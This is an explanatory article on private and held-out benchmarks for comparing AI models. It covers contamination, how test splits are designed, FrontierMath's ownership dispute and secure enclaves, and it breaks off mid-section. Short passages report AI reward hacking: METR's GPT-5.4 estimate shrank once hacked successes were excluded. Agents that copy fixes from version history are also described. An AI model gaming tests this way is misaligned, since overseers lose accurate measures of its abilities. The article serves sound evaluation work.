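# Held-out and private test sets in independent comparisons of AI models

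## One test for many developers' models, and how it can be spoiled

A held-out test set consists of questions that AI developers have not seen and no model has been trained on. Organisations that compare models from different companies use such sets because a score is evidence of ability only if the model had to work out the answers. A held-out set is private if its owner publishes neither the questions nor the answers. It is semi-private if the owner keeps it unpublished but has sent it to commercial models through their developers' servers, where some trace may remain.

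A standard test of AI models is usually called a "benchmark". In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark's content into the questions (or items), the answer key, a rule for deciding whether a model's output matches the key, and a method for combining the item results into one number. In the simplest case, that number is the percentage of items the model gets right.

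### Why everyone should sit the same test

AI companies publish test results for their own models, and many have adopted policies that tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, according to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. But each company writes its own policy and chooses its own tests, settings and danger thresholds, so one company's statement that its model falls below a threshold cannot be compared with another's. An independent tester, an organisation that tests models it did not build, can give every company's model the same test items under the same conditions.

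OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives METR's "time horizon" as an example of such a common scale. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed at a chosen rate. A two-hour horizon means the same thing whichever company built the agent.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places AI models on a common scale using a statistical model first developed for exams. Each AI model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI (2026) fitted this statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks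 while assessing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them were held-out sets. The comparison does not establish that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, because the two lists contain different benchmarks, which may require different skills. DeepSeek V4 also scored lower than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 32% against 46%, on a hacking test that CAISI does not count among its held-out sets.

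Other testers include Epoch AI (2026), a nonprofit that runs benchmarks, collects results and combines more than three dozen benchmarks into a single index. It also does paid work for AI companies; OpenAI, for example, commissioned a set of research-level mathematics problems from it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the safety benchmark AILuminate. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. The UK AI Security Institute is CAISI's British counterpart, and the two sometimes test together, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI may be changing its name, since a NIST page describes much the same role under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

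### Four ways to score without ability

Contamination occurs when a model's score reflects exposure to the test's questions or answers rather than ability. It can happen in four main ways.

Test leakage occurs when a test's items enter a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which calls this "benchleaking", describes a case involving HumanEval, a public set of short Python exercises. When Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one exercise, it answered and then wrote out the next four exercises in the set with their reference solutions, none of which had been in its input. It also reproduced a misspelling from the original, "examble".

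Test-targeted training, often called "benchmaxxing", doesn't require stolen test items. A developer who knows a benchmark can write thousands of similar problems, train the model on its answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. The model then improves more on the test than on the work the test is meant to represent. One way to look for this is to alter familiar tasks slightly, as the benchmark MaxxBench does by changing a requirement or the starting code in 89 software tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. One would expect such drops from models tuned to the originals, but leaked items could also cause them, and some of the altered tasks may be harder.

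In solution lookup, a model finds the answer during the test. A coding task from a real project may come with the project's version history, which may contain the fix the task asks for. An agent that reads the history can copy the fix without understanding the bug. OpenAI warns of this and of answer files left behind by mistake, and its definition of contamination covers answers that a model finds by browsing the web.

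The last route is adaptive overfitting, in which a score rises because a developer chose or changed versions of a model in response to earlier scores on the same test. This can happen even if nobody sees the questions. Truong and colleagues recount that Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. Choosing the best of many versions can raise the score even if all are equally able. On a test of 100 questions, a model that can solve 60% of such questions will typically score about five points above or below 60% by luck. If 27 equally able versions each had independent luck, the best score would average about 70%. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

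Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, is a separate problem that can also inflate a result, and keeping the questions secret does not fix the flaw. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after excluding successes that human reviewers had judged to be hacks.

Testers often check for contamination by measuring the public-private gap, a model's score on published items minus its score on comparable unpublished ones. A large gap suggests leakage or test-targeted training on the published items. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it can also mean that the hidden items have leaked. For that reason, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign of such a leak.

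### Unequal exposure

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and gets all of those right, and that it would solve a share *p* of the rest by ability. Its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

which is the same as *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). The second form separates ability from the bonus that memorising adds. Take two firms whose models both have *p* = 0.60. The first firm's model has memorised a fifth of the test, so it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. The second firm's model has memorised nothing and scores 0.60. Anyone reading the leaderboard sees an eight-point lead between two equal models.

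If both models had memorised a fifth of the questions, both would have scored 68%. That score would overstate each model's ability, but the comparison between them would be right. More generally, if every model has the same *c*, the difference between any two scores is (1 − *c*) times the difference in ability. With *c* = 0.20, for example, a true lead of ten points appears as eight. The ranking stays the same unless *c* is 1, in which case every model gets full marks.

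When *c* differs between firms, the ranking can reverse. A weaker model with *p* = 0.55 that has memorised a fifth of the items scores 64%, ahead of the unexposed model at 60%. Memorising only about 11% of the test would bring it level. For ranking firms, a leak that reaches only some of them is therefore a bigger concern than whether the test has leaked at all.

The formula assumes that the memorised items are no easier than the rest. If models mostly memorise questions they could have solved anyway, the bonus is smaller.

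Exposure differs widely between firms. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how much of HumanEval four companies' base models would write out unprompted. A base model has had its first, broad training on text but has not yet been tuned into an assistant. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out 96%, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 74%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 9% and Tencent's Hy3-preview 7%. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest average of the four, at 85.2. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four.

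That second ranking needs some care, because marking all leaked items wrong also removes credit for questions the model could have solved unaided. The adjusted score is (1 − *c*)*p*, which is a lower bound on *p*, not an estimate of it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the adjustment takes ERNIE from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE had leaked 80.1% of GSM8K, so to score 17.2% it must have solved about 86% of the remaining items. Its real ability on such problems may be much nearer 86% than 17%. It may also be lower than 86%, since the check counted only word-for-word reproductions and could have missed other items the model had memorised. The leak rates are strong evidence that exposure was unequal, but they don't establish which of the four models is best.

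### Sequestered data before language models

Face recognition researchers met these problems in the early 1990s, when papers commonly reported accuracy above 95% on collections of fewer than 50 people. Few papers used the same pictures, so nobody could tell which method was better. The US Defense Department's FERET programme set out to fix this by building one large collection of photographs and holding part of it back. According to *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998), the collection held 1,564 sets of images of 1,199 people by July 1996. Researchers received 503 of the sets to develop their methods on, and the government "sequestered" the others.

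The separation was still incomplete in the September 1996 test, which mixed released images with withheld ones. Each research group ran the test on its own premises over three days while one of the organisers watched. Groups had to finish training before the test began, and the image files had random names so that no program could match faces by file name.

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2006 was stricter. Twenty-two organisations from ten countries submitted algorithms to be tested on sequestered data, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* defines as data "not previously seen by the researchers or developers". Developers could train on anything they liked, including a large set of images that NIST had released for an earlier challenge, but they had to hand over finished software. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006 Protocol* (2005) required the programs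 to run on a stand-alone machine with no internet access, and said NIST would wipe the disks and reinstall everything to make sure participants kept to the rules. Jackson's *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (2007) reported that the test used 50,000 images the participants had never seen.

That arrangement brought the software to the data, but testing most commercial AI models means sending each question to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict rule that treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network.

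Most of them work at Kaggle, a company that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010 and has its own method of holding data back. Contestants receive all the test examples without the answers and submit a prediction for each. Kaggle scores each entry on two portions of the test, without telling contestants which examples are in which portion. Scores on the public portion appear immediately on a live leaderboard, while scores on the private portion stay hidden until the competition closes and determine the winner. Tuning entries to the leaderboard therefore helps a team's final ranking only if the improvement carries over to the private portion.

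This design also lets researchers measure adaptive overfitting by comparing the two scores. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared them for 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and were surprised to find little overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets, or with public and private portions that contained different kinds of data.

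Other kinds of contamination gave Kaggle more trouble. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and kept the timestamps, so contestants could work out the labels from the file dates. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data and used it to their advantage. The reassuring result of 2019 came from contestants who mostly built models for one task from the data provided. Language models, by contrast, train on much of the internet, including old competitions, and every major one that Sculley and colleagues have tested shows detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets.

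## How private and split test sets are built

A Kaggle host starts with an existing collection of data and decides which part to hide. People who test language models usually have to create the collection first, because questions already online may be in the models' training data. They commission new questions under confidentiality terms, check them, divide them into published and unpublished parts, and decide who may hold the answers. A mistake at any of these steps can make a comparison between firms unreliable, even if no questions or answers leak.

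### Writing and checking the questions

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. They signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, according to the news site The Decoder, and Epoch asked them not to email the problems or type them into online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in over a hundred subjects, had nearly 1,000 contributors and a prize fund of $500,000.

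MLCommons hired suppliers to write the prompts for AILuminate, which are meant to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons considered more than 25 organisations, invited six to make full proposals and chose three. Each supplied about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm in the test. The prompts had to be new, and suppliers had to declare where they had used a language model to help write them. MLCommons owns everything the suppliers wrote.

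Test builders next check whether the questions are sound and how hard they are. The ARC Prize Foundation did this for its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by paying members of the public to try them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 407 participants, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. A puzzle was kept only if at least two participants solved some part of it within two attempts. Reviewers then compared the remaining puzzles side by side and treated two as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both.

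Screening test questions with AI models can expose the questions to the models' developers. Before anyone could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, several leading AI models had to fail it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. The unpublished questions went through the same filter. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so these questions have probably been on those servers too, and the unpublished part of the exam is better described as semi-private. To avoid this exposure, a tester has to judge difficulty with people or with models that run on the tester's own machines.

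Errors can also survive careful review. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. But *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June 2026 Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set.

### Why the split should be random

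If a test's builders choose at random which questions from a single pool to publish, the published and hidden parts will differ in difficulty, topic and author only by chance. A model that has not been exposed to any of the questions should score about the same on both parts, so the hidden part serves as a control, like the untreated group in a medical trial.

The formula from the previous section shows what goes wrong without a fair split. Let *p*₁ be the share of published items that a model could solve by ability and *p*₂ the same share for the hidden items. If the model has memorised a share *c* of the published items, its public-private gap is

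(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *c*(1 − *p*₁)

The tester wants to measure *c*(1 − *p*₁), the bonus from memorising. The rest of the gap is a difference in difficulty, which a random split brings to zero on average.

If a benchmark's developers keep their best problems for the hidden set, those problems may be harder than the published ones. A model that has seen neither set might then solve 70% of the published problems and 60% of the hidden ones, and the ten-point gap would make it look contaminated. Hidden problems that are too easy can conceal a real leak. In the earlier example, memorising raised a model's score on the published problems from 60% to 68%. If the hidden problems were easy enough for that model to solve 68% of them, there would be no gap.

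A further difficulty is that *p*₁ − *p*₂ varies from model to model when the hidden part is made differently from the published part. If the hidden part contains more geometry, for example, a model that is weak at geometry will look as though it had memorised the published part. Testers can still learn something by comparing the gaps of different models. If ten models that finished training before the test came out all score about ten points lower on the hidden part, and an eleventh scores 25 points lower, the eleventh should be investigated. This comparison requires some models that are known not to have seen the published part, and it assumes that the newer model has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as they do.

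Chance also produces gaps between a model's scores on the two sets, and these gaps can be large when the sets are small. For a model that gets half the items right, the typical chance difference between two sets of *n* items each is the square root of 0.5/*n*, which is about 6.5 percentage points for 120 items and about 0.65 for 12,000. Randomly splitting a small pool can also leave one set harder than the other, so it makes sense to measure each item's difficulty first and then balance the two sets.

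Random splitting has a weakness when the pool contains families of similar questions. AILuminate's suppliers, for example, could write several prompts as variants of one seed, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. If the draw treats each variant separately, some will go into the published set and others into the hidden set, so training on the published variants also prepares a model for the hidden ones. Scores on both sets then rise, and the gap between them stays small. Assigning each family to a single set avoids this, as does removing near-duplicates before the draw, which the makers of ARC-AGI-2 did.

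Many testers publish a few items to show what the test looks like. Epoch, for example, has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Those 12 are nearly useless for comparing a model's scores on public and private problems, because a model that solves half of all the problems would typically score about 15 points higher or lower on the 12 than on the rest by chance.

### ARC-AGI's three tiers

The ARC-AGI tests have public, semi-private and fully private tasks. Anyone may use the public tasks, including for training. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private tasks for its main leaderboard, which covers commercial models, and requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks. To qualify, a commercial service must also earn more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that a company with many paying customers has to build models that work outside the test. That incentive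 is plausible, but large companies also gain the most publicity from a high score.

The fully private tasks are for the ARC Prize competition, and only a few trusted parties hold them. Contestants submit programs to be run on the tasks, so the tasks stay with the tester. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers would require sending the tasks to those servers, unless both sides use something like a secure enclave, a protected computer whose contents its operator cannot read. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, scored 24% on the private tasks.

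As a result, the strongest models are rarely tested on the best-protected questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of small interactive games, with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With the Foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company, its best score was 62.7%. Both scores are reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and come from semi-private games.

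The Foundation now tries to make the tiers equally hard for people. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, and *ARC-AGI-2* lists this among the old version's flaws. For the new version, the makers calculated the share of people who solved each task and grouped the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by one percentage point across the three evaluation sets. The split still wasn't random, because newly written tasks went mainly into the hidden sets and tasks that had already been public stayed public. The sets may therefore still differ in style or in how hard machines find them.

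When an outside team asks the Foundation to verify a result, the Foundation accepts the score only if the team's public and semi-private results are close enough. How close depends on how well the two sets match:

| Version | Semi-private tasks | Fully private tasks | Harder for models | Permitted gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 100 | Semi-private | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 120 | About equal | 3 |
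| ARC-AGI-3 | 55 | 55 | Public | 15 |

The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict for models in the middle of the scale, and an honest team could fail the check. For a model that solves half the tasks, luck in the choice of the 120 semi-private tasks alone shifts the score by about 4.6 points. Matching the sets on human difficulty reduces this somewhat, but only if models struggle with the same tasks as people. The 15-point limit for ARC-AGI-3 looks too loose, since a model could memorise a fair amount and still pass.

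ARC-AGI-3 has a looser limit because its designers did not try to match the hidden set to the public one. They published 25 games as a demonstration and gave the 110 hidden games largely different mechanics. A matched hidden set can reveal that a model has memorised the public items, but it gives little protection against test-targeted training. A developer can use a model to generate millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind, scores rise on both sets and the gap between them stays near zero. Chollet and colleagues warned that models' current dependence on knowledge of a field was producing new forms of contamination.

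The designers also meant the hidden games to be harder than the public ones, but the ARC Prize Foundation's current policy says that the semi-private games are easier and that models should be expected to score higher on them. An unmatched set like this makes a poor control because even its makers could not predict whether an uncontaminated model would score higher or lower on it than on the public games.

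A tester without enough questions to build two hidden sets has to choose between one that resembles the published set, which can measure leakage, and one that differs from it, which is harder to prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 has only 55 games in each of its hidden sets, which makes building both kinds difficult.

### The unpublished part of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is mainly a public test. Its makers released 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect models that had overfitted to the public questions or gamed them. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the private questions as "of equal quality and difficulty". The public and private questions went through the same filter, rounds of expert review and final approval, which makes the private set a good basis for a control.

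A private set would be useful for this test. Of the models its makers tested before releasing it, DeepSeek R1 scored highest, at 8.5%. GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, scored 25.3%. The makers list such later models separately because their developers could have seen the test. The top score on Scale's leaderboard has since reached 54.8%. Models became much more capable over this period, so most of the rise may well be real. Scores on the private questions would show how much of the rise also appears on unpublished questions, but Scale Labs does not report any.

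In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated edition of the exam, in which harder questions from the held-out set replaced some easy public ones. This keeps the public test difficult, but it leaves fewer hidden questions for checking whether models have memorised the public ones. If the harder questions are moved first, those that remain will be easier than the original selection, so a comparison with the public questions will understate any memorising. A separate reserve of replacement questions would avoid the problem.

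### Practice, official and reserve prompts in AILuminate

For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool of prompts. Each set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. Developers can get the whole practice set on request, and 1,200 of its prompts are public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade systems. It also had reserve prompts written, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs of overfitting.

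This is the cleanest split of the designs described here, and the sets are large enough for a useful comparison of practice and official results. Within a single hazard category, chance would typically produce a gap of no more than about two percentage points between them. A developer whose chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 8% of the official ones would therefore need to explain the difference.

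Developers can also use the practice set to train a chatbot to handle those prompts well, and because the official prompts are of the same kind, its grade will improve too. This is partly intended in a safety test, since a chatbot that has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is safer in that respect. But a good grade then applies only to the kinds of harmful requests in the pool. The prompts imitate users who ask directly or use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues state that neither type of user represents an expert who adapts to the chatbot's replies.

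MLCommons keeps its grader secret as well. A group of language models decides whether each answer breaks the rules, and their identities and training data are confidential. Even with the questions hidden, a developer with a copy of the grader could use it to filter its chatbot's output and block every answer that would be marked as harmful. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even though it was not completely safe.

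### FrontierMath and the ownership of the answers

In all three designs, the organisation that runs the test controls the hidden questions. FrontierMath was an exception, though few people knew this when the test appeared in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper on the test to thank OpenAI for its support.

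The terms became public over the following weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a set of even harder problems.

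OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the material was only verbal, as Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged to critics. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but conceded that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. It said it should have done so systematically, and promised that future contributors would learn about funding and access before they took part.

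For the 50 holdout problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch argued that it could then test OpenAI's models, and everyone else's, against answers that no developer had. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score for o3 but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch also argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests because they need to know how good their models are.

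The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a problem is not held out if the developer can read it. If Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could hire others, or even the same ones. No rival had this advantage, since Epoch could not show them the questions. Romer also argued that OpenAI had a reason to lie, because in a market where one firm may take everything, a false claim only has to be believed until the firm is ahead.

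Romer is right that withholding the solutions is weak protection. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so solving all 50 would take OpenAI well under a year of one person's work, spread over several specialists. The promise not to train on the problems also leaves room for adaptive overfitting. McAleese's statement ruled this out for o1 and o3, but not for later models. None of this is evidence that OpenAI misused the problems, but it could have, and outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't.

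Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not allow an independent assessment of o3. But Epoch tested the model after its release, and it scored around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. There are several possible innocent explanations for the drop from 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and notes that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's result.

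Results on ARC-AGI-1 make an innocent explanation for o3's lower score on FrontierMath more likely. An early version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks with modest computing power and 88% with much more, while the version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI did not own those tasks or have their solutions, yet the score still fell. Differences between the two versions and in the computing power they used could account for much of the drop on FrontierMath.

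Epoch's assessment did not settle the question the holdout was meant to help answer. Under the terms Epoch had described, OpenAI had solutions to all but about 50 of the 290 problems. Since June 2026, FrontierMath has had 295 problems in its main section and 43 in its hardest, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI's results page for the revised test gives scores for the unpublished problems as a whole, but not separately for those OpenAI has not seen.

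A separate figure would help reveal only a large effect. With 50 problems in one group and about 240 in the other, a model that solves half of them would typically show a gap of around eight points by chance, so only a gap of 16 points or more would stand out. Epoch could do somewhat better by checking whether OpenAI's models gain more from the shared problems than Google's or Anthropic's do, since all three companies' models would gain if the shared problems were simply easier.

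FrontierMath's unpublished problems are a held-out set for most developers, but a large part of them are not held out from OpenAI. This doesn't affect comparisons between Google's and Anthropic's models, but a narrow lead for an OpenAI model is open to doubt, even if the company has kept its promise.

An AI developer can fund a test without getting special access to it. The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from AI companies, but its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to semi-private or private tasks. FrontierMath's problem was that one of the companies being compared had commissioned the test and owned the answers.

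### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Some questions would have to stay secret even if no model could memorise them, because their answers could help someone cause harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. Experts supplied the answers from practical experience, including knowledge that rarely appears in print. These answers could help someone grow a dangerous virus, so SecureBio restricts access to the test. Tests of hacking ability raise a similar concern, since the reference solution to a realistic task may be a working attack.

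In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would keep its testing methods confidential because revealing them would make the tests easier to manipulate. It also said it would leave sensitive and national security information out of its published results.

Public tests can avoid revealing dangerous information by leaving out subjects that involve it. Humanity's Last Exam bans questions related to weapons of mass destruction, which makes it safe to publish but means it doesn't cover the area that worries governments most. AILuminate can publish some prompts about such weapons because the prompts only request harmful information, and the test doesn't supply the answers.

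Test sets may be kept private to prevent misuse or to make comparisons fair, and the two purposes require withholding them from different people. A hazardous test has to be kept from the public, but AI companies may have good reason to hold it, since they need to know whether a model is dangerous before they release it. Several of them have run the Virology Capabilities Test on their own models. For fair comparison, a held-out set has to be kept from AI companies above all. If developers keep a virology test on their own computers, it may be well protected against misuse, but others have no assurance that the developers' models have not been tuned to it.

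## Running a private test without showing it to the developer

Running a private test can reveal its questions to the developer, even if the tester never publishes them or gives anyone a copy. Most leading commercial models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers. The tester sends each question to those servers through an API, an interface that lets outside programs use the model. Encryption hides the question on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer, so the developer receives the whole test in plain text.

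Showing the questions to the developer seldom affects the score of the model being tested, because that model finished training before the questions arrived. But if the developer keeps the questions, deliberately or in a forgotten log, they can enter the training data of its next model and distort later comparisons. Withholding the answer key is weak protection, as Romer argued about FrontierMath. Even without the answers, a developer can use the questions to decide what practice material to write.

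*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking research in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to OpenAI, because the researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no guarantee that OpenAI wouldn't train on the conversations. The survey counted about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks that OpenAI could have used, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained a later model on any of them.

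### What the usual protections leave to trust

A tester can keep its questions from the developer if the developer has published the model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, because the tester can download them and run the model on its own machines. The developer then has to trust the tester to run the model properly. But a large model may need more hardware than the tester owns, and renting access from a hosting company shows the questions to that company.

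When a tester compares an open-weights model with a closed one, only the closed model's developer receives the questions. If the tester repeats the comparison with each firm's next model, only that developer will have had a chance to prepare.

Few developers of closed models will lend out the weights, which are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside tester that had received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark private.

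Testers of closed models therefore rely mainly on promises. Under a no-logging agreement, also called zero data retention, the developer agrees to discard each question after processing it. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models under such agreements and works with the companies to prevent accidental storage, but Chollet and colleagues still see some risk that the semi-private tasks will leak. The tester can't inspect the servers to check whether a debugging log or a backup has kept a copy, and the developer may not know either. Once test questions are mixed in with millions of ordinary conversations, they can be hard to find and filter out.

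A contract can penalize misuse, but penalties deter only a developer that expects to be caught. If the developer's next model scores higher, the tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model improved or the questions leaked.

A developer's terms can also change from one model to the next. When Anthropic introduced a new data retention policy with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, some testers withheld their private prompts from the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This protected the prompts but left the comparison incomplete.

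A tester can use an anonymous account to hide its identity from the developer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and access keys that companies supply for benchmarking. This mix is used to measure the performance of commercial AI services, and the anonymous accounts make it harder for a company to give a known tester better service. In a private test, anonymity would make the questions harder to pick out from other traffic. However, the developer would still receive them in plain text, and a tester that hides its identity can hardly negotiate a no-logging agreement. A few hundred difficult questions in the same format may also reveal that the account belongs to a tester.

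The developer and the tester could instead give the model and the questions to a third party. They would then need to find an organisation that the developer trusts with the model's weights and the tester trusts with the questions.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave uses hardware to reduce the need for this trust. It is a protected part of a computer, often a whole virtual machine, that the computer's owner can't read or secretly alter. Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers in the cloud, because a dishonest cloud company could otherwise read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and return false results.

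The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A cloud employee who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only scrambled data.

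The tester also needs to know what the software inside the enclave will do with the questions, which encryption doesn't show. The enclave therefore measures its software as it loads, layer by layer: firmware, operating system, the program that runs packaged applications, and the application itself. Before each layer passes control to the next, it computes the next layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the code.

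The enclave then produces an attestation report. Let *m* be the list of fingerprints, *r* a random number chosen by the tester, and *k* a public key that the enclave created when it started. The report contains (*m*, *r*, *k*) and a signature over all three that traces back to the chip's built-in secrets. Before sending anything, the tester makes four checks:

1. The signature belongs to a genuine chip, according to the manufacturer's certificates.
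2. The number *r* is the one the tester just chose, so nobody is replaying an old report.
3. The fingerprints in *m* match those of the software the tester expects.
4. The encrypted connection uses *k*, so it ends inside this enclave and not in another machine that has merely obtained a valid report.

The third check requires knowing what the fingerprints should be. A fingerprint alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one. With reproducible builds, the software's makers publish source code that compiles to exactly the same file every time, so anyone can build it and compute the fingerprint independently. The tester can also let others do this, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

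The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. The tester has to trust the manufacturer for these layers, as it already does for the signing key. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one tester.

If the rest of the software is sound, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the questions. Outsiders have also found ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the enclave, or make two memory addresses refer to the same data. After someone discovers a weakness, attestation lets the tester reject any machine that still has the old firmware, but it can't recover questions that have already leaked.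 Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to believe, but they note that one broken enclave would then be enough to expose the questions.

### Code that both sides approve

As described so far, the enclave protects a single customer from the machine's owner. A private test has two customers, the developer and the tester, who also need protection from each other. The developer's code for running the model could copy the questions out of the enclave, and the tester's code could copy the weights.

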